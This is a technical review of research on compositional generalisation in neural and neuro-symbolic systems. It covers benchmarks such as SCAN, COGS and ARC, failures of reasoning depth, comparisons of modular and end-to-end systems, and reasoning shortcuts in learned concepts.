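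| Training data, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy on the held-out case |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

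The training set in the first row has 60 per cent more sentences than the original COGS, but the extra sentences made no difference. The new tenses, which add no new kinds of noun phrase, changed the average by less than the variation between runs. In 120 versions of SCAN, accuracy also rose with variety in much the same way for new verbs and new structures. This is strong evidence against the view that transformers have a special difficulty with structure, and it agrees with the findings on varied image data.

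Similar changes to add variety raised average accuracy on SLOG, a harder extension of COGS, from 27.7 to only 47.7 per cent. Accuracy on one case, in which nouns with relative clauses become subjects, rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent. The 92.4 per cent result also depended on constructions that don't occur in any natural language.

### Large language models on the old tests

Least-to-most prompting produced the largest change on SCAN. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used it on one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, giving the model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones, solve those in order and use the results to answer the whole command. The model got at least 99 per cent of the length test right, compared with 16 per cent when prompted to reason step by step in the ordinary way. An ordinary language model could therefore do the length test, although the people who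 wrote the examples had supplied the method for breaking up the commands.

Fu and Liu tested what training alone can do for two mid-sized language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Supervised training makes a model imitate the correct answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their reinforcement learning, the model writes eight complete answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One version rewards only completely correct answers, while another gives partial credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern.

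They added GeoQuery, a small set of geography questions, with tests that hold out either templates or longer queries. The reinforcement-learning figures here are for the right-or-wrong reward.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
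| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

The supervised columns show the more striking change from the early results. CFQ scores rose from under 20 per cent to around 80 with ordinary supervised training, so most of the improvement must come from the larger, pretrained models. These benchmarks had been public for years, however, so their pretraining data may have included some of the material. Size and pretraining also don't guarantee improvement, as both models did worse on "turn left" than Lake and Baroni's best small network.

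Reinforcement learning added a few points in most cases. Partial credit gave the highest score on SCAN's length test, 23.4 per cent for Llama. When Llama had ten attempts at each command, it produced at least one correct answer for 23.8 per cent of commands after supervised training, and for at most 24.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to choose a correct answer it could already produce. Fu and Liu also found that the supervised models' mistakes contained more fragments common in the training answers, which suggests that these models were relying on familiar patterns.

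### Whether the tests measure composition

The notation a test uses for its answers can lower a network's score. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) identifies three incidental details of COGS's formulas that strongly affect accuracy. In training, for example, prepositional phrases never come early in a sentence, so the network never has to attach one to a low-numbered variable. As Moisio and colleagues recount, the *ReCOGS* experiments added filler words such as "um" and moved some phrases to the front of the sentence. These changes raised accuracy on the subject case from 0 to 20.5 per cent without changing the sentences' meaning.

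The order in which the network writes its answer also matters. Moisio and colleagues give the example "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", where the formula should have a question mark in place of the recipient. The formula is a list of statements joined by "and", so changing their order doesn't change its logical meaning. In the original order, the network has to fill in the roles before it has introduced the jacket, and it often puts a question mark in two of them. It wrote too many question marks in 63 per cent of answers with this order, and in 18 per cent when the format introduced the jacket first.

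Two of the COGS cases are practically impossible for a network trained only on COGS. Their deeply nested sentences are longer than those in training, so the answers need variable names that don't appear in the training data. Failure on these cases therefore doesn't show whether the network can handle nesting.

Tests can also be too easy. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical cases in COGS, where a known word takes a new position, amount to filling in fixed templates. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation either. The actions in its answers depend very little on one another, so a simple model can do well without composing in any interesting way.

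Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which these benchmarks did not rank models in roughly the same order, as they should if they all measured one ability. Their own results also undermine compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as divergence rose, but when Moisio and colleagues increased divergence by adding new constructions to the training data, accuracy rose.

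These objections mean that a score of 0 on COGS can't support a claim about what transformers can learn, because it reflects a particular answer format and an unusually narrow set of sentences. They don't explain away the early networks' failures on commands that people would find trivial.

### Finding a combination that reaches a goal

SCAN's input specifies which actions to perform and in what order, so the learner only has to interpret it. Many real problems specify only the desired result. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a test called TranSGrid to cover this case. The learner sees a 6-by-6 board of digits and a target board, and has to write a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

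A move can shift a row or column by one cell, swap two neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a block of four cells. There are 86 different moves, which gives about 260 quadrillion sequences of nine moves. The moves also interfere with one another. If someone shifts a row left, rotates a block that overlaps it, and shifts the row back, at most four cells will have changed. No single move produces the resulting pattern, and little on the board indicates that three moves took place.

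Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples that needed one to nine moves. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6 per cent of an ordinary test set. It solved 55.3 per cent of TranSGrid, a test set built to include many interfering combinations, and 15.8 per cent of the hardest third, where reference solutions took nine to twelve moves. Most of that third needed longer solutions than any training example, but the gap between the two tests was also clear at lengths seen in training.

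Qi and colleagues then made the task easier in two ways. When the moves acted on separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose to 78.4 per cent, so interference seems to account for nearly all of the gap. When the network received every move except the last, it scored 65.3 per cent when allowed one answer and 78.4 per cent when allowed eight. They regard both changes as restoring ordinary performance, but the single-answer score is still well short of the ordinary 79.6 per cent.

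TranSGrid adds a kind of composition that SCAN and COGS leave out, in which a part's effect depends on what comes before and after it. It also adds a search problem, and the networks had to write a solution without trying out moves on the board, which would be hard for a person too. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the results don't show how a large language model that can reason at length or run code would do.

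### New combinations, greater depth and simple slips

A wrong answer to a long problem can have at least three causes:

- The learner can't combine the parts, even in a short problem.
- It can combine them, but its method breaks down when the problem has more levels or more facts to keep consistent.
- Its method is right, but it makes an occasional slip, and one slip spoils the answer.

Slips alone can have a large effect. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets N steps right with probability p^N. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

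0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A system that follows a rule correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would still fail nearly two-thirds of 1,000-step problems, assuming its errors are independent. With 99.99 per cent accuracy per step, it would solve about 90 per cent of them, and with 99 per cent, about 1 in 23,000. To tell occasional slips from a missing rule, a researcher has to look at how accuracy changes with length and where the first mistake occurs.

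In Fu and Liu's results on SCAN's length test, Llama's answers followed the right pattern at 92 per cent of positions on average, and 23 per cent of the answers were entirely right. If errors at that rate were independent, even the shortest answers, with 24 actions, would be entirely right only 15 per cent of the time, and longer ones less often. The errors must therefore cluster in some answers, and accuracy did fall sharply on the longer ones.

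#### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument about depth began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, on puzzles they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and ten take 1,023.

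"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size their reasoning got shorter, although they were still within their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

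Critics, including Alex Lawsen, raised three main objections:

- Large puzzles need very long answers, and some models stated that they were cutting the list of moves short to save space.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, so the test counted models as wrong for failing to do the impossible.
- When asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve much larger Towers of Hanoi.

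The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, but it affects only the larger river crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31. The number of moves can't explain that difference, but familiarity might, because the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in textbooks and online.

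Output limits explain the failures on the largest towers, but are a less convincing explanation for those on ten discs. If each move takes about ten tokens, the full list of moves needs about 10,000, and the limit was 64,000. Occasional wrong moves could account for much of the failure on ten discs, since a model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would produce a complete solution only 36 per cent of the time.

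The programs show that the models had identified the general rule, but not that the models could carry it out themselves, because an interpreter ran the programs. This hardly matters to an engineer, since the combined system solves the puzzle.

#### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied depth more systematically in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*. They gave five language models three kinds of task, each with 5 to 50 steps: rotating and rearranging a small grid, updating seven variables, and tracking alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link can imply others. They fitted the p^N formula to each model's results.

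Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the variables, with 98 per cent accuracy at five steps and 55 per cent at 50. The fitted accuracy per step was 98.7 per cent, which predicts 52 per cent at 50 steps, so the decline is consistent with a constant error rate per step.

The alliance task gave different results, with 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failing across all models and depths. Claude again did best. Its fitted accuracy of 86.3 per cent per step predicts 48 per cent success at five steps and 23 per cent at ten, but it scored 35 and 5 per cent. That decline is too steep for a constant error rate. The structure of the task may explain this, because a single wrong link affects every relationship that depends on it, and the model has to keep all the pairs consistent at once. This is better evidence of a limit on depth than failure on a long list of moves would be.

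Asking the models to write out the full state at every step didn't help. Chapra and colleagues also found that the models reached 14.5 per cent of their correct final answers through faulty working, so final-answer accuracy somewhat overstates how well they reasoned.

The other four models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Llama 3.3. None was a specialised reasoning model, and all are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results show how depth can make a language model fail but don't establish the limits of current models.

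### Which failures remain in late 2026

It is still easy to get small transformers trained from scratch on narrow data to fail on short new combinations. Language models with 7 or 8 billion weights fail much less often, and get about four-fifths of COGS and CFQ right after supervised training. They still fail most of SCAN's length test when they have to write the actions directly. The strongest models can no longer be generally unable to compose. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly translate university mathematics into Lean correctly, which is far harder than turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula.

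The remaining failures in language models are patchier and may be partly predictable. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that a network represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. Concepts can interfere when their directions are close together, but not when they are at right angles. Lu and colleagues measured the angles between individual concepts and used them to predict which combinations would cause errors, without running any combined inputs.

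The predictions were better than chance in small networks trained on SCAN. They also worked in language models, for questions that require combining two facts and for recalling facts in different languages. A model might recall a fact in English but not in Russian. Like the uneven results with colours in Lake and Baroni's later network, these findings suggest that the variables such networks learn are only approximate.

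The evidence on depth comes from the Apple puzzles and the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, which both used older models, from 2025 or earlier. General-purpose models have since written olympiad-level proofs without a proof checker. Such proofs require long chains of dependent steps, so today's best models can't have a general limit of five or ten steps. They could still have a low limit on tasks where every new fact changes many others.

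Any model that works through a long task without checking itself is prone to slips. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets it complete tasks only about ten times longer with the same reliability. A model that completes 1,000 steps nine times in ten would complete 10,000 only about a third of the time. Running code, checking intermediate results and starting again after an error can all stop slips from accumulating this way, and the checks don't have to be symbolic. For calculations and proofs, though, an interpreter or proof checker is usually the easiest way to get exact checks.

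## Whether the gains come from modular structure or from supplied knowledge

When a modular system beats an end-to-end network on new combinations, the gain may come from supplied information rather than from the modules. Designers usually give the modular system information that the network has to work out for itself, such as which steps a question needs or which objects matter. Few researchers have run experiments that separate the two explanations by changing the structure while keeping the information the same, or the reverse.

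### The same modules, wired differently

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) came closest to answering this, with a test called SQOOP. Each picture shows five randomly placed letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each first character appears with only one second character during training. Training therefore covers 144 questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. A network that always sees A paired with B can ignore the second character and still get every training question right. Every version has a million training examples, so the versions differ only in how many different character pairs those examples cover.

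The module networks in this study have three modules of the same design. One receives the first character's name, one the second character's name and one the relation. In the "tree" wiring, the first two modules process the picture separately and the third combines their results. In the "chain" wiring, each module passes its result to the next.

| System | What the designers fixed | Errors on new pairs |
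|---|---|---|
| Module network, tree | Wiring, and which word each module receives | Almost none |
| Module network, tree | Wiring only | 27% |
| Module network, chain | Wiring, and which word each module receives | Barely better than guessing |
| MAC (end-to-end) | Neither | 14% |
| FiLM (end-to-end) | Neither | 35% |

The chain performed well when training included every pair, so it could do the task. It failed only on new pairs, where it did worse than networks with no such modules. Dividing a network into modules therefore does not ensure that it generalises to new pairs, and the wrong division can make generalisation worse.

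Supplying the knowledge without a suitable structure didn't work well either. Bahdanau and colleagues altered MAC so that half of its steps always attended to the first character and half to the second. Ordinary MAC found a general solution by itself in three of 15 runs, with about 0.5 per cent errors, and the altered network did worse than those runs. End-to-end training can therefore find a general solution, but it doesn't do so reliably.

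They also trained models to select between the tree and the chain. When the tree started with a probability of 10 per cent, models trained on the hardest version stayed with the chain, and their error rate was 32 or 48 per cent, depending on the type of module. When the tree started at 50 per cent, the error rate was below 2 per cent. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 10 per cent would be a very lucky start on a realistic problem, because the number of possible layouts is enormous.

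*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) warns against comparing module networks directly with other networks on SQOOP, because the module networks receive the best layout in advance. That is a fair objection to comparing the tree with MAC, but it doesn't apply to comparing the tree with the chain, since both received the same words in the same order. The gain evidently came from a structure that the designers knew matched the task.

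### Whether training finds the right division of labour

If training could find the match, designers wouldn't have to supply it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks to see how often it does. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a label c that says which rule to apply. Each rule is a different weighted sum,

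y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

A modular network has one module per rule. Every module proposes an answer ŷₘ, and the network adds up the proposals in proportion to weights pₘ:

ŷ = Σ pₘ ŷₘ.

Ideally, the weight is 1 for the module that specialises in the current rule and 0 for the rest. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs with roughly the same number of adjustable weights:

- a monolithic network;
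- a modular network that learns the weights pₘ from the whole input;
- a modular network that learns them from the rule label alone;
- a modular network whose designers assign each rule to its own module.

The last design performed best in most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules (the tasks had between 2 and 32). Ordinary modular networks beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic networks sometimes did better. Training often left some modules unused while others handled several rules, a problem known as collapse, which got worse as the number of rules grew. Learning the weights from the rule label alone reduced collapse somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

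The winning design's advantage was an instruction about how to use the rule label. All four designs received the label, so the winner had no extra information about any particular example. It also couldn't compute anything the others couldn't, since Mittal and colleagues prove that a large enough monolithic network can represent every function the modular ones can. This result agrees with the theory and experiments on matched modules, in which the right modules helped greatly but were hard to find.

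The study is weaker evidence about compositional generalisation. Its tests under new conditions used larger numbers or sequences of a different length, and none held out combinations of rules. The networks also trained with untuned settings on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Modules might help more when data are scarce.

### An iterative logic network

*Grounding vs. Compositionality*, by Mahnoor Shahid and Hannes Rothe, tests whether a system that has learned to recognise symbols can automatically reason with them in new ways, using pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. Their iterative Logic Tensor Network keeps a table of how probable each digit is in each cell. On each pass, it adjusts the table to satisfy the rules better, chooses tentative digits and continues from there. Training compares the table with the correct solution after each pass. Their "grounding-only" baseline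 is a Logic Tensor Network that produces the whole solution in one step.

| What is new in the test | Iterative network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 31 of 50 solved | 4 of 50 solved |
| Arithmetic rules, as in KenKen puzzles | 52% | 22% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 36% | 4% |

Shahid and Rothe's results can't establish their conclusion that reasoning doesn't emerge from symbol recognition and needs a training objective of its own. Despite its name, the baseline trains on finished solutions, which it can't produce without applying the rules. It also lacks the other network's iterative loop, so the two differ in both objective and architecture. The loop alone might explain the result on hard puzzles, since the baseline has to do in one step what the other network does in many. Keeping the loop and scoring only the final pass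 would separate the two explanations.

The study compares two neuro-symbolic systems and has no purely neural solver either. A recurrent network that made the same number of passes without logical rules would show whether the logic contributed anything beyond the repetition.

Only the hard puzzles test new combinations of familiar parts. The digits 5 to 9 and the arithmetic rules are new parts. Shahid and Rothe add the rules to the iterative network's logic at test time, so the network doesn't have to infer them. Neither network could name the new digits, but the iterative one could tell them apart, which is enough to apply a rule against repeating a digit.

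A third version of the network received the correct symbols instead of pictures and trained only on reasoning. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the constraints, compared with 0.76 for the full network, even though its task should have been easier. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain readings makes the reasoning more robust. The gap may also mean that details of training strongly affect these scores.

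### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a neuro-symbolic system with a serious neural competitor, π0. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The team fine-tuned it to play the Tower of Hanoi with a simulated arm, using blocks instead of discs. Their neuro-symbolic system uses a planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out.

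One copy of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received one step at a time from a perfect plan.

| | Neuro-symbolic | End-to-end VLA | VLA with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

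Training the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes, while fine-tuning each copy of π0 took more than a day and a half. The energy figures exclude π0's original training.

Planning explains little of the gap on three blocks, because the copy with a perfect plan didn't finish a single game. Duggan and colleagues attribute most failures to imprecise movement, and a rough calculation supports them. Three blocks take seven moves. If moves succeed independently, the single-move success rates imply that the neuro-symbolic system should finish 0.99⁷ ≈ 93 per cent of games and the end-to-end VLA 0.87⁷ ≈ 38 per cent. The actual figures were 95 and 34 per cent, so most of the difference seems to come from how reliably each system picks up and puts down a block.

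Four blocks take 15 moves, for which the same calculation predicts 86 and 12 per cent. The VLA's score of zero suggests a problem besides clumsiness. Both copies of π0 started to replay the three-block game, moving the first block towards the right-hand platform when four blocks require the middle one. Duggan and colleagues hadn't expected the end-to-end copy to manage a game it had never seen. But the other copy made the same mistake despite having a correct instruction in a form familiar from training, which is a failure of compositional generalisation, at least for this network with this fine-tuning.

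π0 had more demonstrations, with 300 episodes that included 150 complete games. The neuro-symbolic system had 50 demonstrations of stacking and no complete games. It received other kinds of help, however, some of which Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, describe in more detail:

- People labelled the moves and judged which snapshots showed the same arrangement of blocks.
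- These labels produced a graph of feasible moves, from which a solver inferred the rules. The method assumes that the graph is complete, so a missing move is evidence that the rules forbid it.
- A ready-made planner searched for the sequence of moves.
- A separately trained detector estimated the position of each block.
- A filter showed each movement network only the objects involved in its move, with positions measured from the gripper.
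- The user specified the start and the goal in a form that the planner could use.

The system derives the filter from its learned rules without human input, but its designers decided that it should have one. The filter and the gripper-based positions probably account for much of the system's precision, and a movement network could have both without a planner. A neural planner might also have worked. Given pictures and the rules, GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84 per cent of attempts, but Duggan and colleagues didn't connect GPT-5 to the precise movement networks.

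The choice of neural baseline also matters. Duggan and colleagues kept a default setting in π0's training software meant for a different data format, although they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised another VLA's success rate on a set of long tasks from 17.3 to 97.6 per cent. A baseline that has only imitated demonstrations may therefore perform far below what the same network can achieve.

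*NS-VLA* (2026) is a closer match. It adds a symbolic plan to a VLA's unchanged main network and gives that network the current step in the plan. In 100 trials on a real arm, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a VLA without the plan. But *NS-VLA* also refines its movements by further training on successful attempts, so even here the plan may not account for the whole gain.

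### ARC as an open contest

In each study so far, the same team built or trained both sides of the comparison. The ARC benchmarks instead let each side enter its own best system. An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after it. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Tasks usually combine several simple rules, such as filling enclosed spaces and then recolouring the largest object.

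Scores can come from different sets of tasks. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a public set, a semi-private set that some outside companies may have seen, and a private set, with 120 tasks in each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the semi-private tasks have passed through commercial models' interfaces and so carry some risk of leakage.

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a system that first divides each grid into objects. Language models then look for 22 possible patterns, such as "fill the cavity". The system keeps the patterns that recur across the examples and passes them as hints to Grok-4, which usually writes the answer. On the public set, this raised Grok-4's score from 16.0 to 24.4 per cent.

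Das and colleagues tested two sources of the gain separately. Grok-4 scored 15.0 per cent with a single attempt, 17.5 per cent when it voted over several attempts, 20.5 per cent with hints alone and 24.4 per cent with both. The hints helped more than the voting, but they also involved extra computation and two other language models, so Das and colleagues don't present this as proof that the structure alone was responsible.

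The researchers designed the 22 patterns by hand from 100 training tasks, so people supplied much of the knowledge. For KiVA, a set of visual analogies, the researchers had to write new patterns, and the gains ranged from 3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ARC Lang Solver has no such patterns and uses a language model to write and revise instructions in plain English. In the researchers' own run on ARC, it scored 26.6 per cent, slightly better than the system with the patterns.

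*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts. It solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public set (13.33 per cent), at a cost of $0.000035 per task.

| System | Score | Test set | Cost or limit | Hand-built primitives |
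|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 24.4% | ARC-AGI-2, public | 3–10 attempts by Grok-4 per task, plus preparation | 22 patterns |
| The same, with ARC Lang Solver | 30.8% | ARC-AGI-2, public | Both systems' costs | 22 patterns |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | ARC-AGI-2, public | $0.000035 per task | Pattern-matchers |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard (semi-private) | Contest hardware | Pattern-matchers |
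| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | $19,000 in total | No fixed set |

NVARC won ARC Prize's 2025 contest. Case and Danger call it purely neural, though Das and colleagues call it a hybrid. Case and Danger take the combined score of NVARC and AlexNot as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. The size of the gain is unclear because sources differ on NVARC's own score. ARC Prize gives its winning score as 24.0 per cent on the private set, while Das and colleagues list it at 27.6 per cent. Combining any two solvers that fail on different tasks should also help, whether or not one of them is symbolic, so a proper control would combine NVARC with a second neural solver. Adding AlexNot does, however, cost almost nothing.

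General-purpose models have since beaten all of these scores. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1 per cent. Newer models are tested on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

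This is strong evidence that hand-built primitives aren't necessary for ARC, but weaker evidence about whether they are useful for a given budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a contest limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, and AlexNot's whole run on the public set cost less than a cent.

GPT-6 Astra was trained without a designer's list of symbols, yet it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Its score depended heavily on the surrounding software. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Neither version of the software supplied any rules of the games, but the 37-point difference is far larger than the gain Das and colleagues got from their patterns.

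### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To find out what modular structure itself contributes, a study would have to do several things that these mostly didn't:

- **Equal information.** If one system gets rules, layouts or object positions, the other should get them too, perhaps as text, as labels or as training examples generated from the rules.
- **Shared components.** Both should use the same perception, the same movement networks or the same language model wherever those aren't the subject of the test.
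- **A mismatched version.** A system with equally many modules in the wrong arrangement, like the SQOOP chain, shows whether the division itself helps or only the right division.
- **Equal effort.** Tuning, training and computation at test time should match, and so should memory and other supporting software.
- **The same unseen test.** Only the combinations should be new, and the designers should fix their primitives before they see the test.

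Advocates could object that systems don't need equal information for a fair comparison. One of the main attractions of a neuro-symbolic system is that people can give it rules directly, and someone who already knows the rules of an assembly line has no reason to make a network rediscover them. This is a good argument for an engineer, provided that the comparison counts both the electricity used and the hours people spent on labels, patterns and planners. But it doesn't support the more general claim that modular systems generalise better because they are modular.

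Giving modular and monolithic networks equal information can also be hard, because a monolithic network may have no good way to use it, as the altered version of MAC shows. One solution is to vary the information and measure how much training data it replaces. SQOOP allows a small version of this test. With the wiring and the words fixed, the module network needed only one partner per character in training. With only the wiring fixed, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect with two partners. MAC, with neither fixed, succeeded in one run out of ten with two partners, and some of its runs still had error rates of about 2 per cent with 18 partners.

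## Whether learned symbols mean what their names say

A neuro-symbolic system can have the right rule and still learn the wrong meanings for its symbols. Many of these systems learn their concepts from final answers alone, as the digit-adding systems do, so nothing in training ties the name "pedestrian" to pedestrians. A different assignment of meanings that gives the same answers has the same loss. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) set out to describe these unintended assignments, called reasoning shortcuts, systematically and concluded that they are difficult to deal with.

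Shortcuts also threaten the main argument for modular systems. A concept is useful in new combinations only if it means the same thing in all of them, and correct answers in training don't establish that it does.

### The driving example

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and can go otherwise. A network predicts whether each photograph contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and a symbolic engine applies the rule. The only training labels are "stop" and "go". Marconato and colleagues base a version of this example on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images.

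There are four possible situations, and for each one the network could report any of the four.

| True situation | Right answer | Reports that give it | Right answer in an emergency | Reports that give both right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Go | Red light only |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Stop | Pedestrian, or both |
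| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Stop | Pedestrian, or both |

With the ordinary rule, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from true situations to reports always give the right answer, but only one is the intended mapping. Another swaps pedestrians and red lights, and a third reports just a red light whenever the car has to stop. More photographs wouldn't help, even if they covered all four situations, because all 27 mappings give the same answer in every situation.

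In a second task, the vehicle is in an emergency and may cross a red light, but must still stop for pedestrians. If the system is told whether there is an emergency, and training covers all four combinations of pedestrian and light both with and without one, only 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings give the right answers in both tasks. All four detect pedestrians correctly. They can be wrong about the light only when there is also a pedestrian, because the vehicle must then stop whatever the light shows.

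Restricting the network can be even more effective. Suppose the pedestrian detector can respond only to pedestrians, and the red-light detector only to red lights. On a clear road, both must report nothing. If there is only a red light, the pedestrian detector still reports nothing, so the red-light detector has to report the light or the car won't stop. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian alone. This leaves only the intended mapping, even without the emergency task. But it assumes that the designers can choose which object each detector responds to. If they can only limit each detector to one of the two, without choosing which, the detectors could still swap roles, and the emergency task is needed to rule that out.

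### What makes shortcuts possible

Marconato and colleagues describe these systems in general terms. A concept extractor turns the input into learned concepts, and an inference layer β turns concepts into an answer. If g stands for the true concepts in an input, the extractor defines a mapping α from true concepts to learned ones. The intended mapping leaves every g unchanged. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is therefore

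Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1,

where A is the set of mappings that the network can learn, S is the set of true situations in the training data, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the intended mapping.

If A contains every mapping and S every situation, the sum equals a product with one factor of M^M for each answer, where M is the number of different readings that can produce that answer. The driving rule gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. In digit addition, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that answer alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰.

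The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the coverage of the data, the loss and the family of networks. The rules matter because they determine β. If the label were 2 × pedestrian + red light, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, every situation would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts.

The number of mappings that fit the training data depends on which combinations the data covers. If no training photograph contained both a pedestrian and a red light, the network could report anything in that situation, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 mappings would fit. A few well-chosen examples can rule out wrong mappings. A system trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, as long as the same network reads each image separately.

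The loss can rule out mappings that the answers allow. With the original two sums, the system could also read both 2 and 5 as 4. A loss that requires it to redraw each image from its reading would penalise this, because the system couldn't tell from "4" whether to draw a 2 or a 5.

The choice of network architecture determines which mappings from images to digits can be learned. A network that reads both digits together could learn any of the enormous number of mappings that fit addition. If the same network reads each image separately, and training includes every pair of digits, there are no shortcuts, because 0 + 0 = 0 fixes its reading of 0, 1 + 1 = 2 fixes its reading of 1, and so on. Digit addition, the field's standard example, is therefore an unusually favourable case.

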